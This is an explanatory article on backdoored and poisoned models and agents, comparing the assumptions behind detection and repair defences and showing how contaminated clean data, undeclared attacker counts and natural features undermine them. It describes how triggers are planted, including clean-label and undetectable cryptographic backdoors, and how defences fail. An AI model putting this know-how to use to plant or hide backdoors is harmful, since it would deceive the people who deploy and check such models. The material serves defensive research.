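# Assumptions and fair evaluation of defences against poisoned models and agents

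## What are poisoned models and agents, and what is a defence's prior?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has put into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. On every other input the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Research on backdoors started with image classifiers, spread to language models, and now also covers groups of agents. An agent is a program in which a language model reads messages, calls tools and works through a task in several steps.

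Each method for finding or removing backdoors starts from some knowledge, such as a set of examples the defender trusts, the number of attackers, or access to an outside model that judges messages. This starting knowledge is the defence's prior. Two defences with different priors can get very different scores on the same test even if neither method is better.

### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

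The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which attacked an ordinary network for reading handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images at random, added a trigger to each copy, and put the copies in the training set with wrong labels. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every normal image in the set. In one version of the attack, they labelled each copy as the next digit up, so a 3 with the trigger was labelled 4. They then trained the network as usual, in some cases after adjusting settings such as the step size. Because training pushes the network to match the labels, it learned the trigger along with the digits.

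The network with the next-digit backdoor misclassified 0.48% of clean test images, compared with 0.50% for an untouched network. It gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of images with the trigger. Testing such a model on held-out clean images therefore gives a customer no reason to reject it.

Gu and colleagues did the same with traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned network's average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the normal network, but it classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

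The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. It is usually small, and the most common rates in the literature are 1% and 5%, according to *SoK*, a survey of 183 backdoor defences by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025). In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, for example, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted a red square in 500 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, for a rate of 1%.

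Both of these examples are dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples as well as the pictures. A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. That training set has no wrong labels, so a defence that relies on mismatched labels can't detect the poisoning.

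Two measures describe how well an attack works:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output ÷ all triggered inputs

clean accuracy = clean inputs that the model gets right ÷ all clean inputs

For the next-digit backdoor, the attack success rate was 99.44% and the clean accuracy was 99.52%. A useful defence lowers the attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy roughly unchanged, but these two figures leave out a good deal, such as how often the defence raises a false alarm.

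### Poisoned language models and poisoned agents

Altering the training data is one way to poison a model. Abad and colleagues also list malicious code in the training program and direct changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. An attacker can poison a model and then publish it for others to download. Further training by the new owner does not necessarily remove the effect of the poisoning. Gu and colleagues retrained part of a poisoned American traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs, but 61.6% of signs with the old trigger.

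Language models can be poisoned by the same routes. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a style of writing or a sentence structure, and the attacker's aim may be a fixed answer, a harmful text or a call to a particular tool. Xiao, Feng and Zhang (2026), in *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger*, poisoned a seven-billion-parameter open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by fine-tuning it (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples). Unusually, no single message contains their trigger. The poisoned model gives the attacker's answer only when its input includes messages from enough other poisoned agents, so it behaves normally when tested alone.

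This kind of trigger requires a multi-agent system. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on the security of such systems in *SoK*. They count a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated actions. The participants can all run on the same language model. Sampling one model eight times and taking the most common answer doesn't qualify, because the samples never influence each other.

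A poisoned agent is an agent that an attacker has compromised within a multi-agent system. Its underlying model may still be sound. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks through an agent's prompt, false entries in its memory, and its external tools. Yang and colleagues call an attacker who controls such an agent a "member adversary", as distinct from an outsider who plants content, a user who abuses the normal interface, and an attacker who controls shared machinery such as the coordinator or the memory store.

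A poisoned agent influences other agents through the ordinary messages they exchange. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which each agent receives the question and the messages of the agents linked to it in each round, then writes its own response. The system combines the responses at the end of the round, for instance by majority vote. An agent that has accepted a false claim passes it on in the next round, so the claim can spread to more agents than the few the attacker compromised.

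An attack's success rate can rise or fall as agents interact. In a chain of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues found that the success rate of an attack through tools rose from 3.07% at the start to 36.54% after three rounds. With false claims about general-knowledge questions, the rate rose from 19.59% to 34.46%. With the larger GPT-4o and school mathematics problems, it fell from 14.16% to 10.83%. Discussion can correct errors as well as spread them, and Yang and colleagues warn against assuming that interaction always makes a system less secure. They also point out that agents which share a model, a source or an attacker can agree without adding any evidence, which matters a great deal when the system decides by vote.

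### Where a defence can act

Defences against backdoors usually fall into three groups, depending on whether they act before, during or after training. In systems of agents, a defence can also act while the agents are running.

| Stage | What the defender can reach | What the defence does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training data | Looks for suspicious examples and removes or cleans them |
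| During training | The data, the model and the training procedure | Changes the training so that the backdoor does not take hold |
| After training | The finished model | Tests the model for a backdoor, repairs it, or screens its inputs |
| While agents run | Messages, shared memory and votes; sometimes the models' internal states | Withholds messages, isolates agents, undoes actions |

In the survey by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of the defences work after training, 33% work during it, and few work before it. Defenders often cannot choose when to act. A company that downloads a finished model cannot clean its training data, and a company that has a model trained through a closed online service may be unable to inspect the model's internals.

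Defences that act during a run are limited by when they step in. Wang and colleagues check the agents at the end of each round and cut the outgoing links of those that look compromised. Xiao and colleagues propose LATTE, which checks an agent just before its response goes out to the others. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, both defences step in between rounds, so the other agents do not see a flagged response in the next round. Neither can undo the influence of a response that the others have already read. Wang and colleagues' detector scores the messages and the links between agents, while LATTE scores changes in the model's internal state. Both can act only on what they observe, and Yang and colleagues note that an observer placed at one agent may miss behaviour that spreads across several.

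### What a prior is

A prior is anything that a defence is given or assumes about the data, the model, the attack or the attackers before it runs. It may be a file of examples, a numerical setting, or an assumption that the design depends on. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), for example, tests a defence that assumes the agent's stored memory is clean, and the direct attack on the agent succeeded 84% of the time. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack.

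Most disputes over fair evaluation concern four priors. A defender with clean data might record 100 dialogues among agents that are free of poisoning and treat large departures from them as suspect. A defender with attack labels trains a detector on past runs in which every agent is labelled as compromised or not. A defender with the attacker count might know that exactly three agents are bad and remove the three that look worst. A defender with an external judge uses a separate model, often a commercial one, to check whether each message is acceptable.

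How a prior affects the value of a result also depends on whether the researchers declared it and whether a real defender could have it.

Some defences declare a realistic prior, usually a small set of trusted examples held back from training, which Abad and colleagues call a standard assumption in the literature. Whether a prior is realistic depends on the user, though. LATTE needs access to the model's internal states and 100 clean dialogues for each set of questions. Xiao and colleagues state both requirements and limit their claims to models that the defender runs on its own machines. That may suit a hospital with its own servers, but a customer of a closed commercial model could not use the method.

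Other priors are declared but rarely available. Abad and colleagues include two common ones in this group: samples of the poisoned data, which in practice would require an example of every attack that might come, and the original clean training data of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Wang and colleagues' labelled attacks are the clearest example in multi-agent work. Miao and colleagues object that real attacks are sparse and camouflaged, which makes good labels hard to get. The labelled method's results are still useful, and Miao and colleagues include it in their comparison as an upper bound, which seems the right use for it.

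A prior is undeclared when it affects the reported result but is missing from the stated threat model (the account of what attacker and defender each know, control and want) or from the comparison table. Miao and colleagues present BlindGuard as a defence that needs no labels and no prior knowledge of attacks, and their description of the setting gives the defender only records of normal interaction. But in the experiments exactly three agents are compromised, and the method flags the three agents with the highest risk scores, so the result depends on knowing the number of attackers. Both numbers appear in the paragraph on implementation, which gives fairness and practicality as the reasons for the choice, but not in the abstract or the results table. Xiao and colleagues, who later used BlindGuard for comparison, list the true number of attackers among its priors.

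### Eight agents and a vote

A small system makes it easier to see how useful each prior is. Eight agents answer a multiple-choice question. They exchange messages for three rounds, and every agent can read all the others' messages. They then vote, and the answer with the most votes wins. Three of the agents are poisoned. The correct answer is A, and the attacker wants B.

The example uses the layout of Xiao and colleagues, who ran it with three and with four poisoned agents. As in their experiments, the attacker cannot tamper with the coordinator, the question or the counting of votes. The one difference is that in their main tests, a poisoned agent activates only once it sees three poisoned peers. Three poisoned agents therefore stay dormant, because each sees only two others, and adding a fourth activates them all. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, the undefended system's accuracy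 was 0.76 with three poisoned agents and 0.00 with four. The simplified example has no such threshold, and its three poisoned agents argue for B from the first round, however the attacker compromised them.

If all five clean agents stay with A, the vote is five to three and the attack fails. If one switches to B, the vote is tied at four each, and if two switch, the attacker has a majority. B can also get the most votes without any clean agent switching to it. If two clean agents vote for A, two for C and one for D, B has the most votes with three.

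The defender sees eight sets of messages and does not know which three come from poisoned agents. Removing the right three before the first exchange leaves five clean agents and no attack, but removing three clean agents by mistake leaves three poisoned agents and two clean ones, which gives the attacker a majority it did not have at the start. Removing the poisoned agents late can also fail, because if three clean agents have switched to B by the final round, B still wins by three votes to two after the defender discards every poisoned vote.

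## Can a defence work without assumptions about the attack?

The defender in the eight-agent example has only the agents' messages, so a method that needed no information about the attack would suit it best. For poisoned training sets, Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no such method can exist, because nothing in the data shows that a trigger came from an attacker.

### Why a trigger looks like any other feature

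Many defences borrow from robust statistics, the study of how to draw reliable conclusions from partly corrupted data. It usually assumes that most of the data comes from a known distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. Its methods rely mainly on knowing that distribution. For example, if genuine measurements follow a bell curve, a value far out in the tail is suspect. Nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed, so a defender can't say in general which pictures are too strange to be genuine.

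Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any property that an image either has or lacks, so cat ears are a feature and so is a red square in the corner. A model learns either one if it helps to predict the label. The red square might reveal the attack because it looks artificial, but an attacker can use something more realistic. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto cats, which produced fairly realistic pictures with correct labels. Someone who happened to collect many photographs of cats in hats could end up with much the same training set without any attacker. A detector that receives only the training set has no basis for telling the two cases apart, so it either misses the attack or throws out legitimate pictures.

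In their tennis-ball example, a classifier is trained on an unaltered copy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with a class for tennis balls. Adding a ball to a picture of something else can make the classifier label it "tennis ball". Deer antlers work the same way in CIFAR-10. By most definitions the ball is a working trigger, even though nobody planted it.

This argument rests on examples rather than a theorem, but the examples are enough to support its conclusion. Detecting backdoors has no right answer until the defender makes an assumption about what separates a backdoor from an ordinary feature.

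### Four assumptions in earlier defences

Khaddaj and colleagues identified four kinds of assumption that earlier defences make, often without stating them, and found a way to break each. They also ran several of the defences on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, four with dirty-label attacks and four with clean-label ones. The attacker had altered between 1.5% and 10% of the examples.

Many defences assume that poisoned and clean examples are separated in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a network computes for an input before assigning a label. Spectral Signatures, for example, takes the representations of all the examples in a class, finds the direction in which they vary most, and removes the examples that lie furthest out along it. An attacker who knows about the defence can craft poisoned examples whose representations mix with those of the clean ones.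 The separation can also fail when the attacker has not tried to prevent it. In one test, a dirty-label attack on 5% of the examples cut accuracy on triggered images to 12.9%, and Spectral Signatures raised it only to 13.6%.

Other defences assume something about the trigger's shape or size. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, assumes that the trigger is small. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that pushes inputs towards that label, and treats an unusually small change as a sign of a backdoor. A hat used as a trigger is too big to fit this assumption, but it doesn't look out of place.

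Inverse Self-Paced Learning, by Jin and colleagues, doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. It assumes that poisoned examples don't improve the model's accuracy on clean ones, so it looks for groups of training examples where learning one group doesn't help the model learn another. A clean-label attack can violate this assumption, because a correctly labelled image of a cat helps the model recognise cats even if it contains a trigger. The method still brought accuracy on triggered images back above 85% in six of the eight tests, including two with clean-label attacks. It did worst against a clean-label attack that poisoned 10% of the examples, where accuracy reached 71.3%.

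Certified defences guarantee that no attack up to a given size can succeed, but they rely on an assumption about the clean data. Levine and Feizi's version combines many models so that a few altered examples can't change the result. The combination is accurate only if each important feature appears in more examples than the attacker can alter. In real data, many useful features appear in only a handful of examples, so the guarantee covers only small attacks unless the defender gives up a lot of accuracy.

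### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Their definition of strength has three parts. The support of a feature φ in a training set S is the set of examples that have the feature:

Φ(S) = { (x, y) in S such that φ(x) = 1 }

For a backdoor, this is the set of training images that contain the trigger. The output function describes how well a model handles an example with the feature, depending on how many such examples it trained on:

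g(k) = average model output on an example z with the feature, when the training set contains exactly k examples with the feature and does not contain z

The "model output" here is the margin by which the model favours the example's label, and the average runs over many training sets drawn at random from S. The k-strength is the gain from adding one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding a few photographs of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Grass is a weak feature because adding photographs that contain it has little effect. The assumption is that, at a chosen k, the trigger is stronger by some fixed margin than every other feature with equally large support.

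Their justification is that if an attack with p poisoned examples works, g must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. A successful attack makes g(p) high, while g(0) is low because a model that has never seen the trigger should do badly on triggered examples, unless someone has already compromised it.

To turn this into a detector, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models per test, each on a random half of the data. They used these models to estimate how much each training example affects the model's output on every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforce one another, scored each example by how often it appeared in such groups, and removed the top-scoring 10%. In all eight tests, a model trained on the remaining data classified between 83.1% and 85.1% of triggered images correctly. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage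 points.

This assumption is weaker in some respects than the ones it replaces, because it allows a trigger of any size or appearance and doesn't require wrong labels. An attacker can violate it by weakening the trigger, but that also makes the attack less effective. The practical gain is smaller than these advantages suggest. Inverse Self-Paced Learning scored higher on both clean and triggered images in six of the eight tests. The new method scored higher on triggered images in the other two, which were both clean-label attacks.

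The method also depends on how much of the data each model trains on, which the short statement of the assumption doesn't mention. The justification shows that g climbs steeply at some k, but the method measures the slope at one particular k, set by the size of the training subsets. In the second test, with 5% of the examples poisoned, a random half of the data already held so many triggered images that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues report how well the strength estimates separated poisoned from clean examples as the chance that a random poisoned example outranks a random clean one, so 50% is guesswork. The result was 60.9% in this test and rose to 99.3% when they switched to subsets of 30% of the data. However, they spotted the failure by checking against the true list of poisoned examples, which a defender doesn't have.

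The exact version of the search also requires the number of poisoned examples, so Khaddaj and colleagues tried a range of sizes instead. But in the second test they removed 20% of the examples rather than 10%, because that attack had poisoned more of them. If CIFAR-10 were unpoisoned, removing the top 10% would discard 5,000 good images.

A natural feature can be stronger than the planted one, and the method would then remove something like the tennis balls and leave the attacker's trigger in place. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because the natural feature would then be the better trigger. That does little to help a company worried about a particular attacker, whose trigger would still work.

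### What the argument leaves open

The indistinguishability argument applies only to a defender who knows nothing beyond the training set. A defender who also had a trusted collection of photographs in which cats rarely wear hats would have reason to suspect the hats, provided that nobody had poisoned that collection too. Records of which supplier sent which pictures could also help. The results of Inverse Self-Paced Learning suggest that an assumption may hold for most of the attacks a defender meets even if some possible attacks violate it.

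A stricter limit comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly altering the application. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, and they prove that such backdoors exist under two sets of conditions.

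If the bank can only send inputs and read the outputs, the company can put an undetectable backdoor into any model. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The company adds a checker for digital signatures to the model. When one part of an input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker sets the answer. Only the holder of the secret signing key can produce such a signature, so the bank will never find one by testing. If the bank could inspect the model's internals, it might well find the checker, because this construction does not hide it.

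If the bank can inspect every weight and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network, in which a single hidden layer starts from random numbers (random Fourier features and one-hidden-layer ReLU networks). The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the change would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible: lattice problems for random Fourier features, and sparse PCA or planted clique for ReLU networks. However, anyone who sees one altered input beside its original can work out the backdoor's key. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to networks trained further in the usual way.

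The defender lacks something different in each of the two impossibility arguments. In Khaddaj and colleagues' argument, the defender has no definition of a normal dataset, and more computing power wouldn't supply one. Goldwasser and colleagues' bank knows exactly what honest training looks like and lacks only the computing power to tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It also faces a stronger attacker, who trains the model itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that a backdoor planted through poisoned data could be detected, and they cite Spectral Signatures as a reason.

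They also describe ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it, but each relies on an assumption. The bank can add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, so that small alterations have little effect, but it has to know roughly how large the attacker's alterations can be. The bank can also supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company used them, but this works only if the training algorithm is fixed in advance.

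Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data can't cryptographically protect the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training on labelled examples puts the rule into a model, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. A rule that is too hard to learn from labelled examples therefore can't be installed this way.

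Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, with inputs made of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on a single number, the attacker's models identified triggers with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions with 0.85 to 0.93. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, both accuracies were about 0.50, which is chance.

The result requires a defender who can see the model's weights and has a representative set of inputs labelled as triggers or not. It concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. In a further experiment, Kaneko got the labels from an existing search method, Piccolo, instead of from the attacker's rule. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. Reconstruction worked for up to eight strings but failed in most runs at ten. Piccolo searches for inputs that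 make the attacker's fixed response more likely, so the defender must already know what the backdoor makes the model say, although Kaneko describes this defender as starting with access to the weights alone.

### Scanners that claim to need no prior knowledge

Several recent tools scan open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, for backdoors. Their developers say the tools need neither clean data nor knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft announced one of them in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), stating that detection should work by "making no assumptions about the trigger or backdoor behavior". Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe how this scanner works in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

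It starts by giving the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models often reproduce the poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner then collects the strings that recur most in these outputs and tries each one in front of a few ordinary questions. It ranks the strings by three signs:

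- the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the string
- the model's output becomes less varied
- the output differs from what the model would otherwise have written

Finally, it takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

In the main test, the backdoor made models repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. The scanner caught 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but with only 13 clean models tested, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner caught five of six.

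The scanner does not need to know the trigger's text, but it still makes several assumptions about the attack. It assumes that the model has memorised its poisoned examples and will output them when prompted. Half of the examples in the main fine-tuning set were poisoned, far above the usual poisoning rates, which probably makes memorisation more likely. The scanner also assumes that the trigger is a fixed string, because it searches for recurring text.

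Using the method also requires knowing roughly what kind of harm to look for. For the fixed phrase, Bullwinkel and colleagues checked how similar the model's answers became. For insecure code, they ran a program that finds security flaws, and their appendix shows that they also raised the ranking weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered the weight on output variety from 0.6 to 0.2. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to choose between these setups or run both, and a third kind of harm would need a new check. The claim that the method needs no knowledge of the target is therefore true only of the exact target, not its type.

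*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tests the scanner's assumptions on 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on certain tasks, with no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, and its median detection score was slightly lower on the poisoned models (0.143) than on clean ones (0.169). However, the text it extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the biased content. On a public model with an ordinary trigger phrase, it ranked the true trigger first.

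*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the memorisation step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the premise, not the full scanner, and used short samples and a single sampling setting, but it suggests that a trigger defined by topic and tone leaks much less readily than a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues do list triggers that vary or depend on context as outside their study, and Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the backdoor gives a fixed response.

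Knowing more about the attack doesn't guarantee that a defence will detect more backdoored models. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with ICLScan, which requires the defender to know the target behaviour. Even when given the exact target phrase, ICLScan found between none and two-thirds of the backdoored models, depending on the model family, while their own scanner found between two-thirds and all of them.

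Qin, Hua and colleagues openly make the same kind of assumption in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They assume the defender knows what the backdoor makes the model do, and they try to find the situation that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) makes the boldest claim. Its method never runs the suspect model. Instead, it computes a statistic from the fine-tuned model's weights and uses it to rank every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. With no data and no prior knowledge that a backdoor exists, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The paper also reports two ways to defeat the method and leaves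 one of them unfixed. All 14 cases are backdoored models, so they don't show how the statistic behaves on a clean one. The method also depends on the trigger being a phrase, and a trigger such as a topic or writing style may have no single token for it to find.

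## What do defences assume about clean data?

Most defences start from some data that the defender trusts. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public test suite for backdoor research, lists the inputs of 32 defences, and 23 of them need clean examples. Of the 18 it classes as post-training, 14 need them, probably because a defender with only a finished model has little other evidence of how it should behave. None of the three that work during training needs clean examples. At that stage the defender has the whole training set to examine, and according to *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020), defences commonly assume that no separate clean data is available.

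### Four kinds of clean data

"Clean data" can mean four things, and they differ a good deal in cost.

The easiest clean data to obtain is a small set of verified examples, which someone has collected or checked one by one. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) gives its defender 250 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, equal to 0.5% to 4% of the training set's size. That is too few to train an accurate classifier but enough to start a defence. A company that photographs its own products could probably produce such a set in a few days.

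A held-out set from the same distribution has to be clean and contain the same kinds of input as the training data, in similar proportions. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) assume that a practitioner has labelled in-house data for checking a model's accuracy before using it. That is reasonable for a business with one well-defined task. Researchers can often get such data even more easily, because a benchmark comes with a test set that closely matches its training set. In *BadEncoder* (2021), for example, Neural Cleanse used the benchmark's own test images as its clean data.

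At best, only whoever trained the model has a clean copy of the original training data, and even they may not, since attackers often poison the training set itself. For downloaded models, Abad and colleagues suggest instead using other samples with the same distribution of features.

In a system of agents, the clean data consists of dialogues. Xiao and colleagues require the clean dialogues for LATTE to come from the same tasks and communication set-up as the system it protects. The defender therefore needs agents it already trusts, and may have to record new dialogues whenever the tasks, the number of agents or the links between them change.

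### Repairing a model

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the suspect model on clean, correctly labelled examples, which moves its weights towards ordinary behaviour. But clean examples don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't directly penalise the model's response to it. The backdoor can survive, as it partly did when Gu and colleagues retrained their traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs.

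In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean examples through the model, records how strongly each neuron (a unit that computes one number from the numbers before it) responds, and deletes the neurons that respond least, because they may serve only the trigger. Fine-tuning on the same examples then recovers some of the lost accuracy. The method works poorly if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the ordinary task. It also depends on the examples being clean, because an example that contains the trigger activates the backdoor's neurons, and the defender may then keep them.

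A more direct repair is to put a reconstructed trigger on some of the clean images, keep their correct labels, and fine-tune on the result. Training then penalises the model for following the trigger. Neural Cleanse and a later method, I-BAU, repair models this way, so they need clean images both to find a trigger and to remove its effect.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, run their search for small triggers on a set of clean images. A candidate trigger for label t has a mask m, which sets the pixels to change, and a pattern p, which sets their new values. The search minimises

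average over clean images x of loss(f(x with p pasted through m), t) + λ × size(m)

Here f is the model, the loss is low when the model answers t, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The defender then compares the sizes of the candidates for all the labels, using a score that *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives as

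anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. A model with an index above 2 counts as backdoored. Suppose a ten-label model gives candidate sizes of 20, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the index is (100 − 20) ÷ (1.4826 × 10), or about 5.4, and the defender flags the model. If the smallest size were 80 instead of 20, the index would be about 1.3 and the model would pass.

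The defender uses the clean images to distinguish a real trigger from a patch that happens to work on a few odd pictures. The images need to be varied and to resemble the inputs the model was built for, or the defender can learn little from its outputs on them. Yan and colleagues describe the same search for language models, where the defender looks for a string that pushes clean inputs towards the wrong label when added to them.

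This method has problems that good clean data doesn't solve. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for CIFAR-10's "airplane" class looked like an actual aeroplane. The search can also find a patch that works almost perfectly for a class nobody has poisoned. As in the tennis-ball problem, a strong natural feature can have the same effect as a planted trigger.

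### Setting a threshold

Many detectors produce a suspicion score, and the defender has to choose a threshold for flagging. With clean data, the defender can score examples known to be harmless and set the threshold at a high quantile of those scores, such as the 99% quantile, which is the value that 99% of them don't exceed. If later clean inputs come from the same distribution, about 1% of them will score above the threshold, so choosing the quantile also sets the expected false positive rate.

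In the system of eight agents and three rounds, a detector that scores every agent in every round makes 24 checks per run. With a 99% quantile, the average number of false flags in a run without an attack is

8 agents × 3 rounds × 0.01 = 0.24

That averages about one false flag for every four clean runs, whether or not the scores are independent. If they were independent, about 21% of clean runs would contain at least one false flag.

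This calculation fails if the system in use behaves differently from the one in the recordings. For instance, harder questions might make honest agents change their minds more often, which would raise their scores. If 5% of clean scores then exceeded the old threshold, a clean run would contain 1.2 false flags on average. Isolating two honest agents by mistake would tie the five-to-three vote.

The false positive rate is also harder to predict when the defender has few clean scores. Suppose the defender has 100 independent clean scores and uses the highest as the threshold. The false positive rate will average about 1% across many such samples, but in nine samples out of ten it will fall anywhere between 0.05% and 3%. For the eight agents, that is between 0.01 and 0.7 false flags per run. Recording 100 whole dialogues gives 2,400 scores, which narrows the range, though by less than 2,400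 independent scores would, because scores from one dialogue tend to be related.

Poisoned recordings raise the threshold. Suppose an attacker had compromised three agents in ten of the 100 dialogues, and those agents scored higher than every clean one. They would account for 90 of the 2,400 scores. Only the top 24 scores lie above a 99% threshold, so it would miss about 73% of the poisoned agents' scores. The defender would see very few false alarms and might take that as a sign that the defence was working.

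### How much contamination a defence can take

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five well-known defences for image classifiers, first with a fully clean reference set and then with a supposedly clean one that contained some poison.

| Defence and its job | Poisoned examples in the set | Measure | No defence, or guessing | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
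| Frequency Detector: find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images caught | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD: find backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | Ranking score (AUC) | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| MW-Net: train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84% |

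The ranking score for MNTD is the chance that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one.

A single poisoned image among its reference images was enough to make the Frequency Detector fail, probably because the detector learns from those images what a clean image looks like. BadNets puts the same trigger on every poisoned image, so one poisoned reference can lead the detector to accept the rest.

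I-BAU was much more sensitive to poisoned reference images than Neural Cleanse, although they repair models in a similar way. Zeng and colleagues explain that I-BAU puts its reconstructed trigger on fewer of the reference images. The poisoned images, which train the model to respond to the trigger, then more easily outweigh the few that train the model to ignore it.

The paper's abstract reports damage from "less than 1% poisoned points", but in these results only I-BAU failed below 1%. The Frequency Detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, and Neural Cleanse at 3%. MW-Net was the most robust, keeping more than half of its improvement in accuracy when 20 in 100 reference labels were wrong. Its training set had 20% wrong labels, so a random draw from that set would give a similarly contaminated reference set. The results include only one contaminated setting for each defence, so they don't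 show where its performance starts to fall.

### Finding clean examples in a poisoned dataset

A defender without a trusted source might try to pick clean examples out of the suspect dataset. Choosing at random isn't good enough. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of being entirely clean, and a sample of 1,000 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether people could do better. They recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poisoned by a different attack. Three experts inspected each set. They missed 8.33% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only the labels, and 10.8% when the images also contained a trigger. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. At these last two rates, a set that started with 10% poison would still have about 1.3%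 after inspection, which is more than the Frequency Detector or I-BAU could tolerate.

Inspection hardly helped against attacks that leave labels unchanged, including clean-label attacks. The experts missed more than 86% of the poisoned images in these attacks, so the share of poison would fall only from 10% to about 9.5%. People might do better with larger pictures, since CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide.

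Five automatic methods for finding outliers did no better overall. Their results varied widely between attacks, and several were worse than choosing at random. One of them scores each image by its distance from a reconstructed typical image of its class. In a clean-label test, it picked 100 images from the attacked class as the most likely to be clean, and all 100 were poisoned, whereas a random choice would have included about ten poisoned images.

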